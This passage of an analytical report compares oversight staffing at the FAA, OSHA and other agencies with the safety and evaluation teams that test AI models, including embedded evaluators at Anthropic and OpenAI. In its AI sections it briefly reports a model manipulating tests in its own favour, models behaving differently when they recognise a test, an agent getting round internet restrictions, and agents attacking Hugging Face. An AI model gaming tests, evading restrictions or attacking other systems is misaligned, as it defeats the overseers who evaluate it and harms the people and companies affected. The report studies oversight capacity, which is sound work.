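Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, and nearly as many by inspecting those with the most expected injuries. The two rules can favour different workplaces. The second rule would put a foundry with 50 expected injuries ahead of a warehouse with 20. But if an inspection would prevent 4% of the foundry's injuries and 20% of the warehouse's, inspecting the warehouse would prevent four injuries rather than two.

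The second rule is much easier for an agency to adopt, because it needs only a forecast of injuries. Estimating the effect of a visit requires data on similar sites, some visited and some not.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024), in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, urge OSHA to use machine learning to rank workplaces for inspection. In the best case, 1,000 inspections would prevent 4,800 injuries instead of 2,400, the same gain as doubling the number of inspections. That would offset about nine years of growth at the hypothetical inspectorate in the first section, where the load per inspector rises by 7.8% a year. A new ranking can be ready within months if the data exist. But the doubling is an estimate from past records, and OSHA has not tested it in a new round of inspections.

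#### The sites nobody visits

Targeting fails when the data are misleading. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that choosing firms by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many that comply with every rule. This method also misses dangerous firms that under-report their injuries or have not yet had a serious accident. Like the wrongly sorted cases described earlier, these dangerous firms can stay at the bottom of the ranking for years.

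The best protection is to choose a share of visits at random from all sites, including those that look safe. If a targeted visit prevents 4.8 injuries and a random one 2.4, choosing 100 of 1,000 visits at random prevents 240 fewer injuries than targeting all 1,000, a loss of 5%. The loss would be larger if many random visits went to safe offices. But the agency learns whether its ranking works, and no firm can assume that a clean record on paper rules out an inspection.

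### Delegating checks to the industry

Delegation means letting the overseen organisation, or a body it pays, do checks on the overseer's behalf. It can add capacity within months, because the people doing the checks already work in the industry and know its products. The capacity also grows with the industry, which pays for it.

The FAA began its current programme for delegating work to whole organisations in 2009. Under it, selected Boeing employees inspect aircraft, issue the certificate each needs before delivery, and decide some engineering questions for the agency. An international panel of regulators that reviewed the 737 MAX in 2019 found that about 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 of these employees, or one for every 33. If each FAA staff member spent 1,000 hours a year on this oversight, each Boeing employee's work would receive about 30 hours of it.

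#### The 737 MAX crashes

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators blamed new software that could push the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. A panel found that the FAA had known too little about the software to judge independently whether Boeing had tested it properly. *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, notes that a House committee later described a "culture of concealment" at Boeing.

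The most serious risk of delegation is that overseers who hand over the detailed work may lose the knowledge needed to tell which parts they should have kept. They would then depend on the company to point out what is new or dangerous. The FAA responded by taking back the final certification of individual aircraft, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022.

#### The October 2024 audit

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight. Boeing workers had opened it during a repair to damaged rivets and closed it without putting the bolts back. Congress had already asked the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General to examine how the FAA oversaw Boeing's factories, and the office published *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* in October 2024.

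The FAA did more than 300 audits in three years, when its rules required only 54. But final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves over 6,800 processes. At that pace, auditing them all would take 68 years if each audit covered one process and none went to suppliers. The choice of which processes to audit therefore mattered a great deal. Individual inspectors mostly made that choice, and some picked areas they already knew. Inspectors seldom visited outside the weekday first shift, so they missed tasks that Boeing did only at other times.

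The audit system recorded a process only if the inspector found a fault, so the FAA could not tell which areas were sound and which it had never examined. Inspectors also treated most faults as isolated. At the 737 factory, they classed three of 107 problems with inspection and testing as systemic, a label that required Boeing to look for the root cause.

Boeing itself disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 cases of noncompliance in those three years. This is evidence that self-reporting works to some extent, but it also shows how much the FAA relied on Boeing to know what was happening in the factory.

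The same audit found that Boeing had reported 34 allegations of pressure on its employees who act for the FAA. The FAA had closed 14 after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been under review for more than 454 days on average. Reviews that take this long are little help to an inspector whose manager wants an aircraft delivered that week.

Part of the remedy was simply to schedule inspections. Boeing could previously present an aircraft to its delegated inspectors whenever it chose, leaving them little time before the delivery date. When FAA staff took over the final inspections, they required Boeing to schedule them. An agency could set the same rule for inspections by delegates.

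#### When to give authority back

In August 2023, five months before the door-plug accident, FAA managers proposed returning the final certification of both aircraft to Boeing. One official said quality had steadily improved. The inspector general analysed the same inspections of 737s and found that the average number of problems per aircraft had risen by 0.091 a month, or nearly three in total since December 2020. FAA inspectors may have become better at finding problems, so the rise does not prove that quality was getting worse, but it did not support the official's claim. The managers also did not know about the open allegations of pressure. The FAA told the auditors that it had criteria for returning authority, but it could not produce any.

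The FAA later ran a trial before returning full certification authority to Boeing on 20 July 2026. From September 2025, FAA and Boeing staff issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks, and FAA (2026) reports that both found comparable production quality over eight months. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that government inspectors will still oversee the factories and will look for defects earlier in production.

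Alternating weeks is a good design because, if Boeing's inspectors were lenient, they should have found fewer faults than the FAA's inspectors in similar aircraft. Its main weakness is that everyone at Boeing knew about the comparison and had a strong reason to do well. The FAA could continue the test with little extra work by having its own staff inspect a random 5% of aircraft after Boeing has finished. With 737 production at 47 a month, that would be about 28 aircraft a year.

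An agency that delegates therefore needs enough of its own staff to check the delegates. After the door-plug accident, the FAA sent about 35 people to Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems for six weeks. They alleged 97 breaches at Boeing and 21 at Spirit, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Boeing had about 48 hours' notice, compared with one to two weeks for a routine audit.

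At a June 2024 hearing, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *FAA Oversight of Aviation Manufacturing* (2025), Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators that the agency had been "too hands off, too focused on paperwork audits". He said it had initially deployed 24 inspectors to the two companies, now had just over 30 and was aiming for 55. Asked how he knew that 55 was right, he called it the agency's best estimate. A calculation of hours per inspection, as described earlier, would have let the senators examine the basis for that number.

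### Automating part of the checking

Software can scan every file or image and pass the suspicious ones to a person. It takes months or years to build and test, but once it works it can handle a larger load at little extra cost. Whether it saves staff time depends mainly on the number of false alarms.

Suppose inspectors spend 15 minutes on each of 10,000 reports, or 2,500 hours in total. A tool now reads the reports, and inspectors spend an hour on each one it flags. The tool flags 90 of the 100 reports that have a serious problem.

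| Share of harmless reports the tool flags | Reports flagged | Inspectors' hours | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 189 | 189 | −92% |
| 5% | 585 | 585 | −77% |
| 24% | 2,466 | 2,466 | −1% |
| 30% | 3,060 | 3,060 | +22% |

A manager also has to compare the ten problems the tool misses with the number inspectors used to miss, which few agencies know.

Sweden's public breast-screening service measured both kinds of error in a randomised trial called MASAI. In one group, two radiologists read every woman's images, as is normal. In the other, software rated the risk of cancer in each examination, and one radiologist read those with lower ratings while two read those with the highest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The service then counted cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which show how many the screening had missed.

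| | With software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers missed | 19.5% | 26.2% |
| Women without cancer recalled for tests | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The software cut the number of readings by 44% without increasing false alarms. It probably did not increase misses either, although the difference between 82 and 93 could easily be chance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm, and some of the cancers diagnosed later were not visible at screening.

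An agency should want this kind of evidence before it relies on a tool, but inspectorates will find it harder to obtain. Factory records vary much more than mammograms, and while a missed cancer usually becomes apparent, a missed fault may never be traced to the check that missed it. The trial also does not show that software can replace people altogether, because a radiologist still read every image.

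Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a computer system to accuse people of fraud. The agency later reviewed its fraud decisions from 2013 to 2015 and found that 85% of the 40,195 made by the system alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The second figure suggests that some staff approved the system's conclusions without checking them properly. The review did not measure how many real frauds the system missed. A safer way to introduce such a system is to run it alongside the normal process for a few months, with staff deciding every case before they see its result.

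### Limiting the load

An agency with the power to do so can reduce the amount of activity until its staff can oversee it. This is the fastest response, and the only one that works however quickly the industry wants to grow. The required cut is:

cut in load = 1 − (target utilisation ÷ current utilisation)

An office has to reduce its load by 29% to return from a utilisation of 1.2 to 0.85. It needs a further cut or a period of overtime to clear the existing backlog.

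Limits lead to delays, higher prices or lost services for the public. These problems are easier to see than the harm from a missed fault, so a limit tends to attract complaints as soon as it takes effect.

#### Fewer flights

The New York radar facility's 170 traffic reductions in a year, made for lack of controllers, amount to about one every two days.

Suppose 36 aircraft an hour are due to land, but a shortage of controllers reduces the landing rate to 30 an hour for three hours. By the end, 18 aircraft are waiting in the air or on the ground elsewhere. If the landing rate then returns to 36 an hour and 24 more aircraft are due each hour, the queue takes another hour and a half to clear. The total delay is about 40 aircraft-hours, or an average of 17 minutes for each of the 144 flights. With 100 passengers on each aircraft, passengers lose about 4,000 hours in total.

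The FAA used a much broader limit during the government shutdown in autumn 2025, when controllers were working without pay and more of them were staying at home. From 7 November the agency ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 major airports, first by 4% and then by 6%. It lifted the order on 17 November, five days after the shutdown ended. On the worst day, airlines cancelled more than 2,000 flights. Assuming 100 passengers per flight, that affected over 200,000 people. Bad weather and other staffing delays contributed to the disruption.

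Such cuts protect the safety margin on the day but do nothing to end the shortage. An agency that uses them every other day, as in New York, is treating a permanent staffing problem as a series of emergencies.

#### Fewer new aircraft

In January 2024, after the door-plug accident, the FAA capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 aircraft a month. Boeing had reached 52 a month in 2018. The cap was mainly meant to make Boeing fix its quality problems, but it also kept the oversight workload from growing while the agency sent more inspectors to the factories.

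The cap may have done the public very little harm at first. Whitaker told the Senate in June 2024 that Boeing was building fewer aircraft than the cap allowed, partly because of its own efforts to improve quality. The FAA later raised the limit in steps and approved 47 a month in May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (2026). Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that by September, slow wing production was delaying the rise to 47. Boeing's next goal is 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

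The cap hurt airlines and passengers more once Boeing could build more aircraft. *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate* (Corry, 2026) puts the company's backlog at 4,870 aircraft. The table shows how long it would take to build them at different rates, assuming no new orders.

| Aircraft per month | Status of this rate | Years to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | Original cap | 10.7 |
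| 47 | Limit since May 2026 | 8.6 |
| 52 | Boeing's target for 2027 | 7.8 |
| 63 | Boeing's long-term target | 6.4 |

Holding production at 38 a month instead of 47 for a year would leave airlines with 108 fewer new aircraft. They would have to keep older ones, which burn more fuel, or offer fewer seats, which raises fares. These costs have to be weighed against how much the cap reduced the chance of another accident, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of that reduction.

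A limit at least gives the company a reason to cooperate. Boeing wants to build more aircraft, and the FAA tied increases in output to five measures of production health. The incentive works only if the company believes the agency will keep the limit until the measures improve.

The cap did not quickly remove the pressure on Boeing's workers. In a company survey of about 2,100 factory staff in May 2024, only 47% agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards. Limiting aircraft production does not give each worker more time if the company also has fewer experienced people or is trying to catch up on late deliveries.

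### Matching the response to the growth

The choice between these responses depends on whether hiring can ever catch up. An office can estimate the fastest growth that its recruitment can support:

maximum yearly growth in trained staff ≈ (recruits it can train in a year ÷ current trained staff) × share who qualify − share of trained staff who leave

If an office can take on recruits equal to 20% of its trained staff each year, 60% of recruits qualify, and 9% of trained staff leave each year, its trained staff can grow by about 3% a year (0.20 × 0.60 − 0.09). To grow by 10% a year, it would need recruits equal to 32% of its trained staff every year. Few offices can train that many while doing their normal work. If better methods also raise output per person by 2% a year, 3% staff growth lets the office keep up with a workload that grows by about 5% a year. If the workload grows faster than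 that for several years, the office has to cut the work, use other people or software to do it, or accept lower coverage.

| Situation | Respond first with | Add | Check that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary surge, such as a rush of applications before a new tax | A short limit on new work, with overtime or trained staff borrowed from elsewhere | Delegation of routine, low-risk checks, with an end date | The load really falls again, and normal standards return with it |
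| Steady growth that recruitment can match | Early hiring, funded by fees that rise with the load | Selection by risk, with some visits chosen at random | Fees do not come with deadlines that make reviews worse |
| Growth faster than any hiring plan | A limit on activity, set by the capacity that exists today | Tested automation and delegation, with independent checks of a random sample, while recruits train | The limit rises only after measured capacity does, and misses have not increased |

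## Assessing safety and evaluation teams for AI models

The people who check AI models may routinely face the hardest case from the last section, in which workload grows faster than any hiring plan. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ their own safety staff, and small outside groups and government institutes also test some of the models.

Safety staff test a model before its developer releases it. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists what outside testers examined in GPT-5, including whether it could work by itself on long tasks, deceive people, help plan laboratory work or attack computer systems. Safety staff also set safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and investigate incidents, including the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write the safety report, often called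 a system card, that the developer publishes with a major model.

A company's safety and evaluation staff can ask for a correction, but its executives decide whether to delay a launch for it. The staff's position is therefore closer to that of Boeing's own inspectors than to the FAA's.

### How many people work on safety

In March 2026, the London business intelligence firm Glass.ai estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4%, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. An estimated 119 of them worked at Anthropic and 254 at the other three companies combined. The columnist turned to Glass.ai after the four companies declined to provide their staff numbers.

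Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. It included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounty programmes. The method can therefore overcount safety staff as well as undercount them.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but again gave no figures. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that the number "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks. This objection is reasonable, because if 100 product engineers each spend a fifth of their time on safeguards, they add the equivalent of 20 full-time people, and a search of job titles would probably miss them. The companies could settle the matter by publishing the hours their staff spend on safety.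 Even if the true number were twice the estimate, it would be under 7% of employees.

The figure of 373 is also too broad for sizing an evaluation team. It covers people who train models to respect human values, people who secure computer systems and people who try to prevent chatbots from harming users' mental health. Many may never test a model before release. An estimate of effective staff would count only the hours spent on testing.

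Safety research has grown quickly by the standards of public agencies. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that about 100 researchers worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and six times as many did by 2025. The number grew about 29% a year, doubling roughly every 2.7 years. Glass.ai's figure of 373 covers a different group, so the two figures should not be combined into a trend.

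### What makes up the load

The testing workload is the number of models multiplied by the number of risks checked in each model and the hours spent on each risk, so growth in these factors compounds. If a developer tests 50% more models for 30% more risks, and each risk takes 30% longer to check, the workload is about 2.5 times as large (1.5 × 1.3 × 1.3).

#### More models

Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told Wired that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had "come down greatly", Gizmodo reports. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches during three and a half years at the company, according to his account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. If Robinson did this work throughout, the launches averaged about 3.5 months apart, which is consistent with Chen's statement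 but doesn't prove it.

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 4 December, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*. The average gap between launches was at most two and a half months. But three launches are a small sample, and if Robinson oversaw the reports for only 30 months of his time at OpenAI, the earlier average gap was also two and a half months.

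Releases are also an incomplete measure, because developers use new models internally before the public sees them. The pace of improvement may be a better guide. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's research from the inside in 2026 and found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate is uncertain, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. If a developer repeats its assessment after every fixed gain in capability, doubling the pace doubles the number of assessments per year.

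Outsiders can do little to check the figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

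#### Less time and harder tests

In 2025 METR said it had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models than it had for the earlier o1, and that its results might therefore be less complete. METR also found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors had received early *checkpoints* of o3 (versions saved during training) as well as the final release candidates. Both accounts can be true. Early access helps testers prepare, but they still need enough time with something close to the finished model.

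A thorough test probably also takes increasingly many hours. The title of a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". One difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Most inspections of machinery have no real equivalent of this problem, because an inspector's presence doesn't change how factory equipment works.

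The scope of the work has widened too. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023 to study risks including persuasion, cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models that copy themselves, according to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026). These risks mostly concern what a model can do. Evaluators now also want to know what a model learned to do during training and what it does when the developer's own staff use it.

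Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks can arise before a model is finished. Outside tests often took place on the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo holds that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If so, having more people test finished models would not have prevented the attack.

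#### Sizing a team for the peaks

Suppose a developer releases eight models a year. Each needs 80 hours of testing in each of six risk areas and 120 hours for the safety report, which comes to 600 hours per model. The team also reviews four internal training runs at 300 hours each and investigates four incidents at 400 hours each.

| Task | Calculation | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and safety reports | 8 × 600 | 4,800 |
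| Reviews of training runs | 4 × 300 | 1,200 |
| Incidents | 4 × 400 | 1,600 |
| Total | | 7,600 |

If each person has 975 case hours and the target utilisation is 85%, as in the earlier office example, the team needs 9.2 people, which rounds up to ten.

The yearly total doesn't show when the workload peaks. If two models are due for release after the same three weeks of testing, the team has 1,200 hours of work to do in that time. Ten people working 40 hours a week can finish it only if they do nothing else, so they would have no time to respond to an incident. Six people would have 720 hours, so either the launches would have to wait two more weeks or the team would leave 40% of the work undone.

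Incidents are the hardest part of this workload to forecast. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports his allegation that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. This is only an allegation, and many of the incidents may have been small. But even at 40 hours each, investigating 80 incidents would take 3,200 hours, or a little under two people working full time for a year.

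### Reorganisations and departures at OpenAI

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, in May 2024. It disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, were among those who left in the summer of 2026. Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, also left.

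Chen said that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety". Heidecke's teams moved under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman has described the wider executive departures as a change in corporate focus, and a source told Axios that they were an overdue removal of weak leaders. Gizmodo points out that there is no direct evidence that Heidecke left because the company was cutting safety procedures to release products faster.

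#### Whether the Preparedness team still exists

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. Other journalists repeated the report, including Dent (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

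The Financial Times report is therefore disputed, and the newspaper had not withdrawn it when *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) compared the two accounts. In both, senior people in different subjects are responsible for different risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job over the change. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Infobae reports that Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team, moved to work on AI systems that can improve themselves.

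For staffing, whether someone still has time for work that crosses subjects matters more than the name. A model that breaks out of a test and attacks another company raises questions about both its hacking skills and its willingness to ignore instructions. If different specialists examine each question, someone has to combine their findings, and Jain may be that person. Outsiders could look for gaps by comparing the risks covered in OpenAI's system cards before and after July.

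#### Lost knowledge

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had broken rules on handling sensitive company information. CNBC (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence does not show which account is correct.

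Korbak had been the technical contact for two outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Whatever the reason for his dismissal, his successor has to learn which records exist and where they are. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, outsiders will need more time to find information that employees could have quickly pointed out.

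Robinson makes a different criticism, saying that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. Achiam called the core of this critique "substantial and correct", and his view carries some weight because he had held senior posts at the company. Hiring such people would take months, but they would bring experience that a young industry cannot quickly develop by itself.

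Robinson was also among OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years. Fast growth alone produces an inexperienced workforce. If a company doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, three-quarters of its people have been there for less than two years.

### Pausing training and moving engineers

Both OpenAI and Anthropic limited their workload in 2026. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the behaviour its developer wants. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

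Anthropic said at the end of August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

The companies presented these measures as responses to incidents, and neither said that its safety staff were overloaded. But a pause also gives staff time to catch up. A team that has worked at a utilisation of 1.2 for ten weeks has a backlog equal to two weeks of its capacity, and two weeks without new work would clear it. As with cuts in flights, this relief is temporary. A pause in evaluation can also add to the backlog, because the developer still has to run the postponed tests before releasing the model.

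Anthropic's transfer of 150 engineers was large compared with Glass.ai's estimate of 119 safety staff. Existing engineers know the company's code and systems, so they can be useful within weeks. But securing a computer network is different work from judging whether a model is deceptive, so not all 150 should count as evaluators. Their old teams also lose capacity, including for maintaining any product safeguards.

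### Outside evaluators

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, CNBC reports. In August 2026, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. As with the FDA's fees, the money will arrive sooner than the trained staff.

In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, three people had a very large amount of material to analyse. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually six, or 18 person-days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or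 missing important details.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed four developers at once, from 16 February to 16 March. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically instead of before each launch, so the formula for inspection intervals applies. If METR returned every six months, a dangerous behaviour gave two months' warning, and a review had a 0.8 probability of detecting it, METR would catch it in time in 27% of cases (2/6 × 0.8). Faster development could shorten the warning.

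One way to shorten the interval is to have evaluators on site all the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged this on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes *embedded evaluators*, who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. The White House accord that several large developers signed later that month also encouraged using outside evaluators, but it is voluntary.

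#### The pledges in December 2026

Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems on 15 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture and the nonprofit SecureBio as further evaluators.

OpenAI took longer and gave less access. In September it published principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with two of the pilots. It uses the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's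 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, with some details from press reports.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, from 15 October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Broadly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs |
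| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved employees, or others once OpenAI knows | Approved researchers |
| Publication | Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data | OpenAI can redact confidential information | OpenAI can redact non-public information and bars results on internal-only models |

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. These messages are useful to investigators because people often mention a problem to colleagues before they report it formally.

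In one of the other two pilots, METR intends to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, though OpenAI says the scope will be smaller than METR proposed. In the other, Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots overall but thinks this one looks more like contract work than oversight.

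OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen access over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and Transluce can complain to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full report. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027. By early December, Anthropic had put its first embedded team in place, while OpenAI had started a narrower programme that did not yet match Altman's promise of "employee-like access".

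#### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He adds that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

At the earlier figure of 975 case hours per person, six people have 5,850 hours a year, enough for about 77% of the invented team's 7,600 hours of work. Anthropic's real load is probably much larger. But METR does not have to repeat everything that Anthropic's own staff do. It could choose a random sample of their tests, repeat those in full and spend the remaining time on risks that nobody at the company is studying. Six people might do this well, but they could not also read every document, so METR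 would have to record what it did not examine.

METR can't easily send help from its own office to its embedded team at Anthropic. The team works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This protects confidential information, but it prevents METR from pooling staff to shorten queues. The team's six members are more than 12% of METR's staff, so similar teams at eight companies would take nearly all of them.

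#### Who pays

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, or about $400 million a year combined.

An evaluation firm that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid giving that developer an unfavourable report. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and thinks funding for evaluations should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Drug industry fees are a possible model, because the law requires companies to pay the FDA and they cannot switch to a more lenient regulator.

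According to CNBC, California's governor signed one law in September 2026 that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and another that creates a register of AI auditors. A bill in Congress also provides for independent verification organisations. Under one proposal, they would need a government licence to test whether developers meet safety criteria. A licence that the government can withdraw gives an evaluator some reason to be strict, but the government then needs enough staff to check the evaluators.

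### Government institutes

OpenAI said in 2025 that it had worked on testing with the US and UK AI safety institutes, as well as with METR, Apollo and another private laboratory. The US institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the UK one is the AI Security Institute. Both institutes received o3 in the same form as the private assessors, by agreement with OpenAI.

Articles 92 and 93 of the EU's AI Act let the European Commission, through its AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose AI model and ask its provider to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can fine providers that refuse. These powers are useful only if the office has enough people who can run and interpret the tests. Anyone judging the office's size should therefore count technical evaluators separately from lawyers and policy staff, just as the FAA office at United needed engine specialists and not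 only general inspectors.

### Comparison with public agencies

| | FAA and FDA | Developers' safety teams | Private outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the load | Often slow, with flights up about 10% in nine years | Unknown, but Anthropic's development pace has roughly doubled by METR's estimate | Unknown, but demand rose sharply in autumn 2026 |
| Who sets the budget | Congress, with some industry fees | The developer | Donors, investors, customers or developers |
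| Duty to inspect | Yes, in law for many sites and products | Mostly the company's own policies | Only what they agree with a developer |
| Power to stop the activity | Yes, within limits | Executives decide | No, but many can publish their findings |
| Published staffing data | Regular workforce reports and audits | The four developers declined to give figures | Some, such as METR's staff list |

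The methods for counting hours, planning for peaks and measuring misses work equally well in all three columns. The largest difference is in the power to demand a correction. Most outside evaluators lack this power, so strictly speaking they are not oversight staff in the sense used here. They rely on the developer's willingness to act and on public pressure.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison also shows a limit on what more staff can achieve. Supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank could demand corrections, yet 31 findings were still open when the bank failed. A METR employee who finds a serious problem at Anthropic has less authority than those supervisors had. Assessments of an embedded programme should therefore track how many findings the developer fixes and how quickly, as well as the number of evaluators.

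The comparison is also misleading about what has to be inspected. Every aircraft leaves the factory slightly different, so the FAA has to keep inspecting them after it approves the design. Copies of an AI model are identical, so testing does not have to grow in proportion to the number of users. But connecting the model to new tools or giving it more freedom can create risks that the original tests did not cover. An agency estimating its workload would therefore need to count these changes as well as new releases, rather than users.

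### How far hiring could fall behind

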